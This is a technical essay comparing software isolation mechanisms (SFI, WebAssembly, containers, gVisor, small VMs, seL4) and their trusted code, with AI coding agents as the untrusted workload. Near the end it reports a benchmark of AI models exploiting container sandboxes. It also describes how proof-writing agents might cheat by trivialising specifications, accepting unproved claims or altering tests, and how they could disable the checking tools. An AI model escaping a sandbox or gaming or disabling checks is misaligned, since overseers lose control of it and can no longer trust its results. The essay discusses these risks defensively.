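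Masks also don't control what the kernel does on a component's behalf. A component that could make system calls might delete files that the rest of the program needs. The 1993 design therefore replaced the component's system calls with requests to trusted code in the same process, which decided whether each request was safe.

### The verifier and the runtime

A bug in the compiler that inserts the masks can leave one out. Most SFI systems therefore use a verifier, a separate program that reads the finished machine code before it runs and rejects it if any risky instruction lacks protection, so the compiler is no longer part of the TCB. NaCl's first verifier, which had about 600 lines of C according to Tan, removed the need to trust an entire set of compilation tools.

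*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) describes LFI, an SFI system for ARM64, the processor design in Apple's current computers and many cloud servers. The core of its verifier is 300 lines of Rust, not counting a disassembler (which translates machine code into readable instructions), a file reader and a list of instruction definitions. Yedidia admits that these dependencies are larger than he would like. The runtime, about 4,000 lines that load programs and handle their requests for files and other services, is also trusted. The processor and the kernel must be trusted too, because LFI uses page tables to stop programs from altering their own code.

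Even a verifier of a few hundred lines can contain a mistake that breaks isolation. In a contest that Google ran in 2009, Mark Dowd discovered that NaCl's verifier accepted a form of jump instruction that an attacker could have used to run arbitrary code. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) reports a formal proof that programs accepted by LFI's verifier stay within their memory regions.

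The protection also depends on which processor the code is compiled for. LLVM, an open-source compiler project that now includes LFI, documents complete rules for rewriting memory accesses and jumps on ARM64. On 64-bit x86, its documentation lists both kinds of rewriting as not yet implemented.

### What SFI costs

Wahbe and colleagues guarded writes and jumps in a set of C programs and measured an average slowdown of 4.3% on a DECstation workstation. Guarding reads as well raised the slowdown to 21.8%, because programs read memory much more often than they write it. In 2024 Yedidia guarded reads, writes and jumps with an average slowdown of 6.4% on an Apple M1 and 7.3% on a rented ARM server. He gave each sandbox a 4-gigabyte region and used an ARM64 feature that lets many read and write instructions force an address into that region as they execute. Leaving reads unguarded cut the slowdown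 to about 1%.

Guarding only writes is faster than guarding reads as well, but it protects only integrity. If the researcher's statistics package ran this way inside a program that held her passwords, it could read them and leak them in its results. The package would still belong to the TCB for the confidentiality of her passwords, even if it could not write outside its region.

SFI saves time when components call each other often. Wahbe and colleagues expressed the gain over separate processes, as a share of total running time, as

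savings = (1 − r)·t_c − h·t_d

where t_c is the share of time spent crossing between components, t_d is the share spent in sandboxed code, h is the slowdown of that code, and r is the cost of an SFI crossing divided by the cost of a crossing between processes. Suppose a program spends 10% of its time on crossings and the other 90% in sandboxed code, with h at 4.3%. SFI breaks even when 0.1 × (1 − r) equals 0.9 × 0.043, so it saves time if its crossings cost less than about 61% as much as crossings between processes.

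A crossing in the SFI prototype took about 1.1 microseconds on the DECstation, compared with about 205 for sending a byte to another process and back through the operating system's standard channel. The best purpose-built alternatives of the time were still about ten times slower than SFI. In four POSTGRES queries that used sandboxed data types, SFI added between 1.7% and 5.7% to the running time, while separate processes would have added an estimated 18.6% to 38.6%.

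The crossing code is also trusted, so it needs care. Kolosick and colleagues (2022), in *Isolation Without Taxation*, found that almost all software fault isolation (SFI) systems still save, clear and restore registers at each crossing, which slows them down and gives developers chances to make mistakes. They report that Mozilla uses SFI to sandbox third-party libraries in Firefox, and that the cloud companies Fastly and Cloudflare use it to run code from different customers side by side.

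### WebAssembly

WebAssembly also confines programs within a process, but does so by restricting the language they are delivered in. A developer compiles a program from C or another language into WebAssembly. The browser or server then checks that the result is valid and compiles it into machine code.

Each memory address in a WebAssembly program is an offset from the start of the program's own memory, and the compiled code adds that offset to the real starting address. The runtime can reserve a large range of addresses and leave the part beyond the program's memory unusable, so the processor stops any access that lands there. When the program calls a function through a computed address, the compiled code checks that the target is a function of the expected type. To use a file or the network, the program must call a function that the host supplies.

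The compiler usually remains trusted because no verifier checks its output. Yedidia puts the LLVM compiler at over 2 million lines, with hundreds of known bugs that can make it generate incorrect code. Cranelift, a smaller compiler built for WebAssembly, has about 200,000 lines and had no such bugs known to threaten security, but the code it generates runs more slowly. An attacker can give the compiler any valid program, and so has many chances to trigger a bug. Researchers have built a verifier for Cranelift's output, but it is slower and more complex than LFI's.

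Yedidia compared LFI with several WebAssembly systems on the same programs:

| System | Slowdown on an ARM cloud server | Slowdown on an Apple M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime, which uses Cranelift | 47.0% | 67.1% |
| Wasm2c, which translates WebAssembly into C | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| WAMR, which uses LLVM | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| Wasm2c with Yedidia's changes | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| LFI | 7.3% | 6.4% |

He was testing his own system, and the comparison covers only seven of his fourteen benchmark programs because the other seven would not run under WebAssembly. His changes to Wasm2c also made it depart from the WebAssembly standard. The results suggest that checking machine code can be faster, but they don't show how large the difference would be for other programs.

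Compatibility can matter more than speed. Slides from the LFI team, published by LLVM (2025), list features that existing libraries lose when developers move them to WebAssembly, including hand-written assembly and the ability to generate code while running. WebAssembly's advantage is that one compiled program can run on many kinds of processor, which suits the web.

### Operating-system sandboxes and containers

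Operating-system sandboxes leave memory protection to the processor and limit system calls. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* explains that Windows performs a security check during most system calls, and that the sandbox makes these checks fail. A sandboxed process can still compute and use memory, but it has to go through a more privileged process for anything else.

Linux offers several separate controls that developers usually combine:

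- A system-call filter is a short program that the kernel runs each time the process makes a system call. It sees which call the process wants and the numbers passed with it, then allows or refuses the call or ends the process. It cannot read a file name stored in the program's memory, so it can forbid opening files but cannot pick out a particular file.
- Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the other running processes or the network. A process cannot open a file that is missing from its view, and it cannot contact the internet if its view contains no outside connection.
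- Landlock lets a process give up access to files outside chosen folders, without help from an administrator. Programs that it starts inherit these limits and cannot remove them.

Suppose the statistics package tries to open the researcher's private key. The filter allows the call because the package needs to open some files. The kernel then looks for the key in the package's view of the file system. If a namespace has hidden the key, the kernel reports that the file does not exist. If the key is still visible but Landlock allows access only to the project folder, the kernel refuses to open it.

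A container is a package of software that runs with its own namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and usually a system-call filter. On a Mac, Apple's Seatbelt restricts a process to the operations its profile permits. The kernel checks the profile when the process tries to open a file, make a network connection or perform another controlled operation.

Chromium's sandboxed process starts with more access than it keeps, so that it can load libraries and read settings, then locks itself down before it handles outside data. An attacker who later takes over the process can use any file or device it left open, so developers have to check what it still has open when the restrictions begin.

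All of these controls share the kernel with everything else on the machine, so the whole kernel stays in the TCB. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, although much of it is drivers that any one computer does not use. According to the FAQ, Chromium's sandbox cannot protect against kernel bugs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) makes the same point about containers, which an attacker can sometimes escape with a single kernel vulnerability. Filters help by making some kernel code unreachable. For example, an attacker cannot exploit a flaw in an obscure system call from a process that cannot make that call.

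The trusted part also includes the code and settings that apply the restrictions. A container with access to the user's whole home folder exposes the keys stored there to the code inside, even if the kernel has no bugs.

These sandboxes barely slow a program's computation and take only slightly longer to start than an ordinary process. In Yedidia's measurements, the simplest Linux system call took 129 nanoseconds on an Apple M1 and 160 on the ARM server. The low overhead helps explain why several AI companies use such sandboxes in their coding agents.

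### User-space kernels

A user-space kernel stands between the sandboxed program and the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's open-source gVisor. When a program tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it in an ordinary process with limited rights. It keeps its own records of open files, memory and running programs, and calls the host's kernel only when it needs a real resource. A program can therefore use hundreds of Linux system calls while gVisor itself uses a smaller set.

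An attacker usually has to exploit a flaw in gVisor first. That gives them control of the gVisor process and any files or connections it holds, but they need another flaw, in the host's kernel or in the restrictions on gVisor, to reach the rest of the machine. Both gVisor and the host's kernel remain trusted, but for different requirements. Keeping a folder confidential depends on gVisor if gVisor can open it; otherwise, the host's kernel may be able to keep the attacker out even after gVisor has failed.

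This arrangement makes system calls much slower. On the ARM server, Yedidia found that the simplest call took 12,019 nanoseconds under gVisor, about 75 times as long as under Linux alone. His test used systrap, which gVisor added in August 2023 and which intercepts calls much faster than its older ptrace method. Passing a byte between two processes took about nine times as long as under Linux.

The effect on a whole program depends on how often it calls the kernel. If a program computes for one second and makes 10,000 of these simple calls, the calls would add about 0.002 seconds under Linux and 0.12 seconds under gVisor. A long statistical calculation might show little difference, while a tool that examines thousands of small files could become noticeably slower. A call that waits for a disk or a network would slow down proportionally less, because much of its time is spent waiting either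 way.

### Small virtual machines

Most instructions in a virtual machine, or guest, run directly on the processor. When the guest uses memory, the processor translates the address twice, first through page tables that the guest's own kernel controls and then through tables that the hypervisor controls. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the first set of tables, but the second set still leads only to memory that belongs to the virtual machine.

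When the guest tries to use a disk or network card, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, and a program called a virtual machine monitor imitates the device. Amazon's Firecracker keeps this monitor small, at tens of thousands of lines of code, by imitating only a few simple devices. Kata Containers works with familiar container tools but runs each container, or a small group of related ones, in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

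Protecting the host from a sandboxed program does not require trusting the guest kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in it may gain control of everything inside the virtual machine but still has to get past the hypervisor or the monitor. The guest kernel does have to be trusted if two programs share the virtual machine and must not read each other's files.

In this design, the guest cannot make ordinary system calls to the host's kernel, but it can still reach some of that kernel, though through a much narrower route than a program in a container. On Linux, the hypervisor is part of the host's kernel, and the guest can trigger its code. The monitor also makes system calls to the host while handling the guest's requests. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a study of small virtual machines for coding agents on Macs, argues that this design puts the host's kernel out of reach, which is true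 of ordinary system calls but not of the hypervisor's code or the monitor's calls.

Programs in virtual machines compute at close to normal speed. Yedidia measured modest slowdowns on an Apple M1, which he attributed to the additional layer of page tables. A virtual machine starts more slowly than a container because its guest kernel has to boot, although small virtual machines can do this in a fraction of a second. To avoid the wait, operators can keep a pool of started machines, which Narasimha considers important when every session gets a new sandbox.

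Virtual machines are also harder to use in the cloud, where a rented server is often already a virtual machine. Running another inside it requires nested virtualisation, which can be slow and is sometimes unavailable. The ARM server in Yedidia's tests did not support it.

### Separation kernels

In 1981 John Rushby proposed the separation kernel, designed to make one computer behave like several separate computers connected by a few known wires. The kernel gives each component its own memory and a turn on the processor. It saves and clears the registers when it switches between components, and it carries data only along channels that the designers have set up. Files, user accounts and network software belong in the components, so the kernel has a much narrower job than an ordinary one.

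Rushby was responding to problems with the security kernels that followed Anderson's work. These kernels enforced one set of rules across the whole system, but some programs in real systems needed exemptions. Developers had to trust those programs as well, so proving the kernel correct was not enough to show that the system was secure.

One of Rushby's examples was a device that encrypts messages between a computer and a network. The message text passes through an encryption component, but the addressing information has to go around it because the network must be able to read where each message is going. A small component called a censor examines this information and allows only data in the expected form. If the separation holds, the developers have to check the encryption component and the censor, but the larger programs that handle communication on either side can have bugs without exposing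 the messages. A malicious program could still get small amounts of secret information past the censor by encoding it in its choice of valid addresses.

The trusted part can be very small. The seL4 kernel, which can enforce isolation, has on the order of ten thousand lines of C. The isolation also depends on correct hardware and on a correct description of the memory and channels each component receives.

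Switching between components can also be fast. Yedidia cites research suggesting that kernels of this type can switch in about 400 processor cycles, compared with thousands for Linux and about 50 for LFI. The design work is a bigger drawback, because developers have to divide the system into components and decide in advance how they will communicate. This suits fixed-purpose equipment better than desktop computers. To run existing programs, developers often have to put a complete operating system inside one component.

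### What "stronger" means

The table lists what someone must trust to isolate a sandboxed program from the rest of the machine, and the processor belongs in every row.

| Mechanism | What enforces the limits | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| SFI with a verifier | Masks in the program's own machine code | The verifier and its dependencies, the runtime, the crossing code, and the kernel functions they use |
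| WebAssembly | Restrictions in the language, plus checks that the compiler adds | The validity checker, the compiler, the runtime, and the kernel functions they use |
| Operating-system sandbox or container | The host's kernel | The entire host kernel, and the settings that define the sandbox |
| User-space kernel | A second kernel in a restricted process | The second kernel for whatever its process can reach; the host's kernel and the restrictions on that process for everything else |
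| Small virtual machine | The processor's virtualisation features and the hypervisor | The hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor, and the host kernel functions they use |
| Separation kernel | A small kernel that controls memory, processor time and channels | That kernel, its configuration, and any component that handles data the requirement protects |

The trusted part's exposure matters as well as its size, because an attacker can use a bug there only if code or input he controls can trigger it. WebAssembly's compiler is far smaller than the Linux kernel, but it processes every instruction in the attacker's program. A kernel behind a strict filter may contain many more bugs, but the sandboxed program can't trigger most of them. Sandboxes that share a process are also more exposed to information leaks through the processor than those in separate virtual machines.

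The same isolation mechanism can be stronger for one program than for another. A JPEG decoder only needs to read its input, use some memory and write its output, so a system-call filter can block nearly everything else and leave very little of the kernel exposed. A coding agent may need to install packages, compile programs and start servers, which requires a much wider range of system calls. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel can handle most of those calls, and the host only has to deal with a few simple devices. A developer might reasonably choose an operating-system sandbox for the decoder and a virtual machine for the agent.

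Prasakis considers small virtual machines stronger than containers but declines to rank them against Seatbelt, because the ranking depends on the threat and on how well each system is implemented. A Seatbelt profile that hides a folder protects it from a program that simply tries to read it. A virtual machine with that folder shared into it does not, but it protects much better against a program that attacks the kernel.

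## How far the boundary itself can be assured

A proof about the code that enforces the boundary could show that isolation will hold against every program an attacker might write, which testing cannot do. The seL4 kernel has some of the most extensive proofs of any kernel, so it is a good example of how much assurance is possible and what remains uncertain.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel. Like Rushby's separation kernel, it leaves files and network software to ordinary processes, along with device drivers. A process can use memory, a communication channel or anything else the kernel manages only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it.

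The central proof about the seL4 kernel is that it is functionally correct. Its developers specified everything the kernel may do, then proved that its C code never does anything else, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The seL4 project notes that this rules out whole classes of programming error, such as buffer overflows.

This proof alone would not make seL4 a good sandbox, since a kernel could faithfully implement a specification that let every process read all memory. The developers therefore also proved that the specification enforces access rules. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) describes these results. Suppose the researcher's statistics package runs in one component, the agent harness runs in another, and the package's only right over the harness is to send it messages:

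- Authority confinement means that the package can never gain a right that the access rules do not already give it, however long the system runs.
- Integrity means that the package can change its own data, the harness's message buffer and the state of the harness's waiting thread, but nothing else.
- Confidentiality means that the package learns nothing about another component unless the rules let information flow to it. If two runs differ only in the harness's secrets and the harness sends nothing back, the package observes the same things in both.

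These guarantees hold whatever the package does, as Bernstein's definition of untrusted code requires. They do not cover what the harness does with the messages it receives.

### Size and cost

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports in *seL4* (2026) that the first proof of the kernel's functional correctness took 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. He puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding the time his team spent on reusable tools. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give about 20 person-years, probably because they include that time. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

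According to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. A kernel ten times as large would then take a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. *Microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), a post on Heiser's blog, calls verifying Linux "completely out of the question". If Heiser is right, the case for keeping trusted code small is stronger than in the original argument, which assumed only that larger programs take more work to check.

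Dividing a system into modules can reduce the effort of verifying it. If developers split a specification of size n into k equal modules and verify each separately, the effort falls from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. Verifying twenty modules would take a twentieth of the effort of verifying one large one. Heiser calls this highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Division also doesn't help much with seL4 itself, because its functions depend heavily on one another.

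Dividing code into small components works better for the software outside the kernel. Heiser's university develops LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4 and consists mostly of such components. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

### What the proofs take on trust

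seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs apply. The examples in the second column show how isolation could fail if a condition did not hold.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm processors) | The kernel leaves one process's data in a register when it switches to another |
| The boot code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts with the wrong permissions |
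| The hardware works as the model predicts | A memory fault changes a permission |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor keeps using a permission that the kernel has withdrawn |
| Devices that access memory directly do not misbehave | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can flow | A program infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

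A list like this is much easier to review than thousands of lines of kernel code. According to the project, its developers have reviewed the low-level code by hand. Manual review is weaker evidence than a proof, but it is more practical for a small amount of code.

The project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in configurations the proofs do not cover. This suggests that the proofs explain much of the difference, since skilled developers working on the same kernel still made mistakes elsewhere. But some of the unverified configurations, such as those for several processor cores, are also harder to get right.

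Independent evidence comes from CompCert, the verified compiler whose flaw Buterin described. Researchers spent about six processor-years testing it with automatically generated programs. In the middle stages of compilation, they found errors in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert. Like seL4's known defects, the flaw Buterin described was outside what the proof covered.

Users also have to run a configuration that the proofs cover. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that developed seL4, list restrictions on the original confidentiality proof. Devices could not access memory directly or send interrupts to programs, and nobody could change the communication channels between partitions. Such restrictions are common in high-assurance systems but would be awkward on a laptop. In March 2026 Heiser wrote that the verification still applied to only one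 processor core, although a version for several cores was in progress.

### Checking a compiler's output

A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far more than the kernel. They use separate tools to prove that the machine code GCC produced for the kernel has the same meaning as the C code, rather than verifying GCC itself. If GCC makes a mistake that changes the kernel's behaviour, the proof should fail, so users don't need to trust the compiler on architectures that support this check.

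A checker can be much simpler than a compiler. The compiler has to choose instructions, assign registers and make the program fast, whereas a checker for sandboxed code only has to confirm that the finished instructions stay within the sandbox. It can also reject anything it does not recognise, because inconveniencing a developer with a mistaken rejection is better than accepting code that could let an attacker escape.

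Mark Dowd showed that Google's verifier for its Native Client sandbox could accept an unsafe jump. Greg Morrisett and colleagues later built RockSalt (2012), another checker for Native Client. They wrote a formal description of the permitted instructions and generated most of the checker from it. They then used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to prove that any program the checker accepts obeys the sandbox's rules on a formal model of part of the x86 instruction set. RockSalt was smaller and faster than Google's verifier, but its users still had to trust the x86 model, the proof assistant and the runtime that handled the program's requests.

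WebAssembly is harder to check because its compilers do not put a standard mask beside every memory access. Whether an access is safe may depend on a value the program computed many instructions earlier. VeriWasm (2021), by Evan Johnson and colleagues, therefore reconstructs the possible paths through the machine code and tracks what the registers can contain. This helps explain why Yedidia found VeriWasm slower and more complex than LFI's verifier. Johnson and colleagues proved that their method was sound, reported no false alarms in their tests and described its use at Fastly.

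Both checkers let developers keep changing a large compiler without repeating a proof about it, but they check only whether the program stays inside its sandbox. Neither would catch a compiler bug that made the statistics package miscalculate a wage, so the accuracy of the estimate would still depend on the compiler.

### An attack on a verified helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested seL4's isolation on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team, hired by DARPA to attack the system, took over its original software. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

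Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and directs a separate flight computer. Klein and colleagues describe a simplified version of the process:

1. The engineers moved the existing Linux software into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They divided the software among several virtual machines and allowed only the communication that each one needed.
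3. They replaced the most important parts with small components that ran directly on seL4. Those for communication, cryptography and mission management used Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors.
4. They analysed the security of the whole system, using what they knew about each component and the connections between them.

The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine. seL4 also restricted the virtual machine monitor, so a flaw in the monitor could affect only that virtual machine. In the small virtual machines common in cloud computing, the monitor usually remains trusted.

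For the second test, the red team received all the code and documentation and had administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they installed their own code in this partition. The test therefore began with the sandboxed software already under the attacker's control. In February 2017 the helicopter flew during the attack, with two test pilots on board according to DARPA (2025). The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not stop the aircraft from operating safely. They could still have sent false data from the camera to the mission manager, so the mission manager validated the data it received.

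Giving the attackers control of the camera software made this a strong test of the boundary. But Anderson's warning about tiger teams applies here, because one team's failure does not show that every attack would fail. The engineers had also changed the architecture, programming languages and communication software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since 2013 came from seL4. The proofs covered the kernel and parts of its configuration, but the argument connecting them to the security of the whole aircraft was informal.

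This approach suits an aircraft because engineers can decide in advance which components it needs and how they communicate. Klein and colleagues expected less benefit in systems whose architecture changes while they run, or whose security depends on large trusted components. Coding agents often install packages and start new services, so a fixed design may be too restrictive inside the sandbox, though it could still suit the sandbox's boundary.

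### Re-scoring Linux's vulnerabilities

HACMS tested one system against one team. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. For each one, they asked what an attacker could do if the same functions ran as separate processes on a microkernel such as seL4.

The researchers imagined a bug-free application that needed a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of them independently judged whether each vulnerability could still violate the application's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to classify three vulnerabilities.

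| Effect of changing to a microkernel | Vulnerabilities | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated, even if nobody has verified the kernel | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but still able to violate confidentiality or integrity | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. Dividing up the operating system eliminated nearly three times as many vulnerabilities as verifying the kernel did on top of that. For example, a flaw in a wireless USB driver could give an attacker control of the whole Linux kernel. On a microkernel, the attacker would gain only the driver's few rights, which the hypothetical application did not depend on.

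One of the unaffected vulnerabilities was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal connection, and an attacker could use that connection to replace the phone's startup software and take control before the kernel ran. A verified kernel cannot prevent this if the hardware lets a driver replace the startup software through access it legitimately needs.

A more basic limitation is that the study evaluated an operating system nobody had built. A real one with all of Linux's functions would contain new code for its services and the messages between them, and some of that code would have vulnerabilities. Because the study re-scored old flaws to see which ones the design would remove, it could not count the flaws the design would introduce or show how attackers would adapt.

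The imagined application was also unusually careful. For instance, it encrypted its network traffic so that a compromised network service could interrupt its messages but not read them. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that most existing applications do not take such precautions, because on Linux they have to trust the whole kernel anyway.

The sample may not represent sandbox escapes very well either. The severity scale rates remotely exploitable flaws higher, while a sandboxed program attacks the kernel from the same machine. The paper estimates a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which is reasonable if the vulnerabilities are independent. But 74 of the 115 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, and 12 of these have almost consecutive numbers and identical ratings. This suggests that related flaws were counted separately, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

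The ratings also depend on judgement. For example, the text rates one file-system flaw as a threat only to availability, while the detailed results also list confidentiality and integrity. Reclassifying one flaw would barely change the totals, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that isolating services limits the damage from many of their flaws.

### Channels outside the model

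In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a service that processes a customer's private data and might secretly pass it to the service's owner. Even if the customer blocked every ordinary way of sending the data, the program could leak it by varying how heavily it used the computer while another program measured the resulting delays. Lampson called such a route a covert channel because nobody had intended it for communication.

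Suppose the researcher's statistics package is malicious and can read her wage data but has no network connection. If a second malicious program on the same computer does have one, the package could signal to it by keeping the processor busy for a 1 and staying idle for a 0. The second program would read the bits by measuring its own speed, then send them over the internet. Even at one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key would leak in just over four minutes.

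A program sends information deliberately through a covert channel and reveals it by accident through a side channel, for example by taking longer to process some passwords than others. seL4's confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, such as a shared record that one program can change and another can observe, but it does not cover timing.

Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, showed how serious this omission can be. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. Before a program's own check on a memory access has finished, the processor may provisionally continue as if the check had passed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker may be able to infer secret data by measuring which later memory accesses are fast.

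Correct software can leak data through the processor it runs on. Spectre was especially damaging for sandboxes that share a process, and browser developers responded partly by putting different websites in separate processes. This leaves less secret data within an attacker's reach, but it does not remove every timing channel between programs that use the same processor.

Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a more general defence in *Time Protection: The Missing OS Abstraction* (2019). When switching between components, the kernel would clear the processor's internal caches and its records of past guesses. It would also divide any larger shared cache between the components, and make each switch take a fixed time so that its length reveals nothing. This reduces performance somewhat, because each component has less cache and must refill what the kernel has cleared. The defence also requires hardware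 that lets the kernel clear or divide everything that could carry information.

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the group has evaluated such mechanisms for seL4 and is working on formalising their correctness. Until that work succeeds on suitable hardware, someone with a strict secrecy requirement might do better to run the untrusted program on a separate computer. Timing channels matter much less when the requirement is that the program must not alter files, because learning a secret does not by itself let a program change anything, although a password could indirectly let it do so.

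### Correct kernels with wrong settings

Every guarantee about seL4 also depends on which capabilities each component receives. If a developer gives one component permission to write to another's memory, the integrity theorem does not rule out those writes. Klein and colleagues note that a system the size of their example has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so a developer setting them up by hand could easily make a mistake.

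Developers can use a tool called CAmkES to reduce the risk of setting permissions incorrectly in a system built on seL4. A developer describes the components and the connections between them, and CAmkES generates the detailed permissions along with a proof that they match the description. Another program grants those permissions when the system starts. In 2018, the proof for this program covered a precise model of it but not its code. The seL4 project now offers verified initialisation for some configurations.

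These tools cannot correct a mistaken description. If a developer's description includes a connection between the statistics package and the program that stores passwords, CAmkES will create it. Most containers don't even come with a proof that their detailed permissions match a simpler description, so a wrong setting can go unnoticed, as qmail's missing memory limit did.

### AI that finds flaws and writes proofs

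AI is making boundary code easier both to attack and to verify. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI models could identify and exploit weaknesses deliberately added to container sandboxes. A later update reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the public test.

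Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, described a similar change in an abstract for seL4's 2026 summit. He wrote that AI code analysis had gone from producing annoying false reports in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. This is one person's observation, not a measurement, and it concerns software in general.

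Faster discovery matters most for large kernels. Biggs and colleagues estimated that Linux had about 13,000 bugs in 2018, assuming an optimistic rate of one bug for every 2,000 lines. Most are probably not exploitable, but attackers and defenders still have many to find. Defenders benefit if they find a flaw first and users install the fix promptly. A computer that nobody updates becomes easier to attack as bug-finding tools improve.

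Proofs could remove more of these flaws at once, if AI makes them practical to write. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 important theorems from seL4. The best earlier result was 27.06%, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The model was given theorem statements, relevant definitions and earlier results that people had already written. Someone starting a new verification project has to work out most of these first.

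At the end of 2025, such proofs were still difficult for general-purpose models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of a seL4 theorem that human experts can prove in three steps, and includes attempts by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Models do much better when they can revise their work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent could try each proof up to thirty times, using the checker's error messages to revise it. It proved all 217 lemmas (intermediate results) in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries. Those libraries matter to sandboxes because Rust's protection against memory errors depends on them.

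Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small but complete Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. If both of them worked on it every day, that would be about 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for seL4's first proof. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official model of the processor.

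The agents' proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 240 lines for each line of xv6. This level of detail let Kaashoek and Zeldovich verify the machine code itself, including the assembly and boot code that the seL4 proofs assume to be correct. The proof also covers several processor cores running at once.

This does not make xv6 a better sandbox than seL4, because xv6's proof does not show that one process cannot learn another's secrets. seL4's confidentiality proof does show this, except for leaks through timing. The comparison of effort is rough, because the two projects proved different things and the later one could build on existing tools and hardware models. AI agents did much of the labour, but people still had to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as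 their paper.

One of their results covers a restricted mode in which xv6 users can run unverified programs. The proof shows that such a program cannot corrupt the kernel, whatever it does. It also cannot change any files except through those already open when it started. But it can print anything on the screen, including a message meant to deceive the user, because the restrictions allow printing.

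Using agents to write proofs adds other risks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote all the code and proofs for programs that check the answers of automated solvers. The researchers assumed that an agent might try to cheat, for example by making a specification trivial, telling the proof tool to accept an unproved statement, or altering the tests. They still had to trust parts of the proof tools, the compilers, the code that reads the input, and the people who reviewed the specifications.

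The tools that guarded against cheating ran under the same operating-system account as the agents. They stopped the attacks the researchers tried, but an agent could have deliberately disabled the tools. Anyone who relies on proofs from an AI agent therefore needs to run the final check where the agent cannot interfere with it.

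## Browsers: dividing code by privilege and by website

Chromium had about 1.7 million lines of code in 2008, roughly 200 times as many as the seL4 kernel had when its developers first verified it. Chromium's developers divided their code, first by privilege and later by website, rather than trying to prove all of it correct. They have published a good deal of data on what each division achieved.

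### The route of a hostile page

Suppose someone opens a page whose author wants to take over her computer. Chromium handles the page in several processes:

1. The network service fetches the page and interprets the server's reply.
2. The browser process, which runs the browser as a whole, chooses a renderer for the page according to the site it came from.
3. The renderer interprets the page's text, decodes its pictures and runs its scripts.
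4. When the page needs something that the renderer cannot reach, such as a file the user wants to upload, the renderer sends a message to a more privileged process. Chromium's system for these messages is called Mojo.
5. The renderer works out what its part of the page looks like, and another process combines the parts into what appears on the screen.

A flaw at any of these steps could let the attacker in, but what he gains depends on the process that contains it. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, guidance for AI agents that look for bugs in the browser, ranks the processes by the strength of their sandboxes:

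| Process | Main work | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Interprets pages and runs their scripts | Strongest |
| Utility process | Does single risky jobs, such as examining a ZIP archive | Strongest |
| Network service | Communicates with websites | Weaker |
| GPU process | Draws graphics | Weaker |
| Browser process | Manages windows, permissions and access to the user's files | None |

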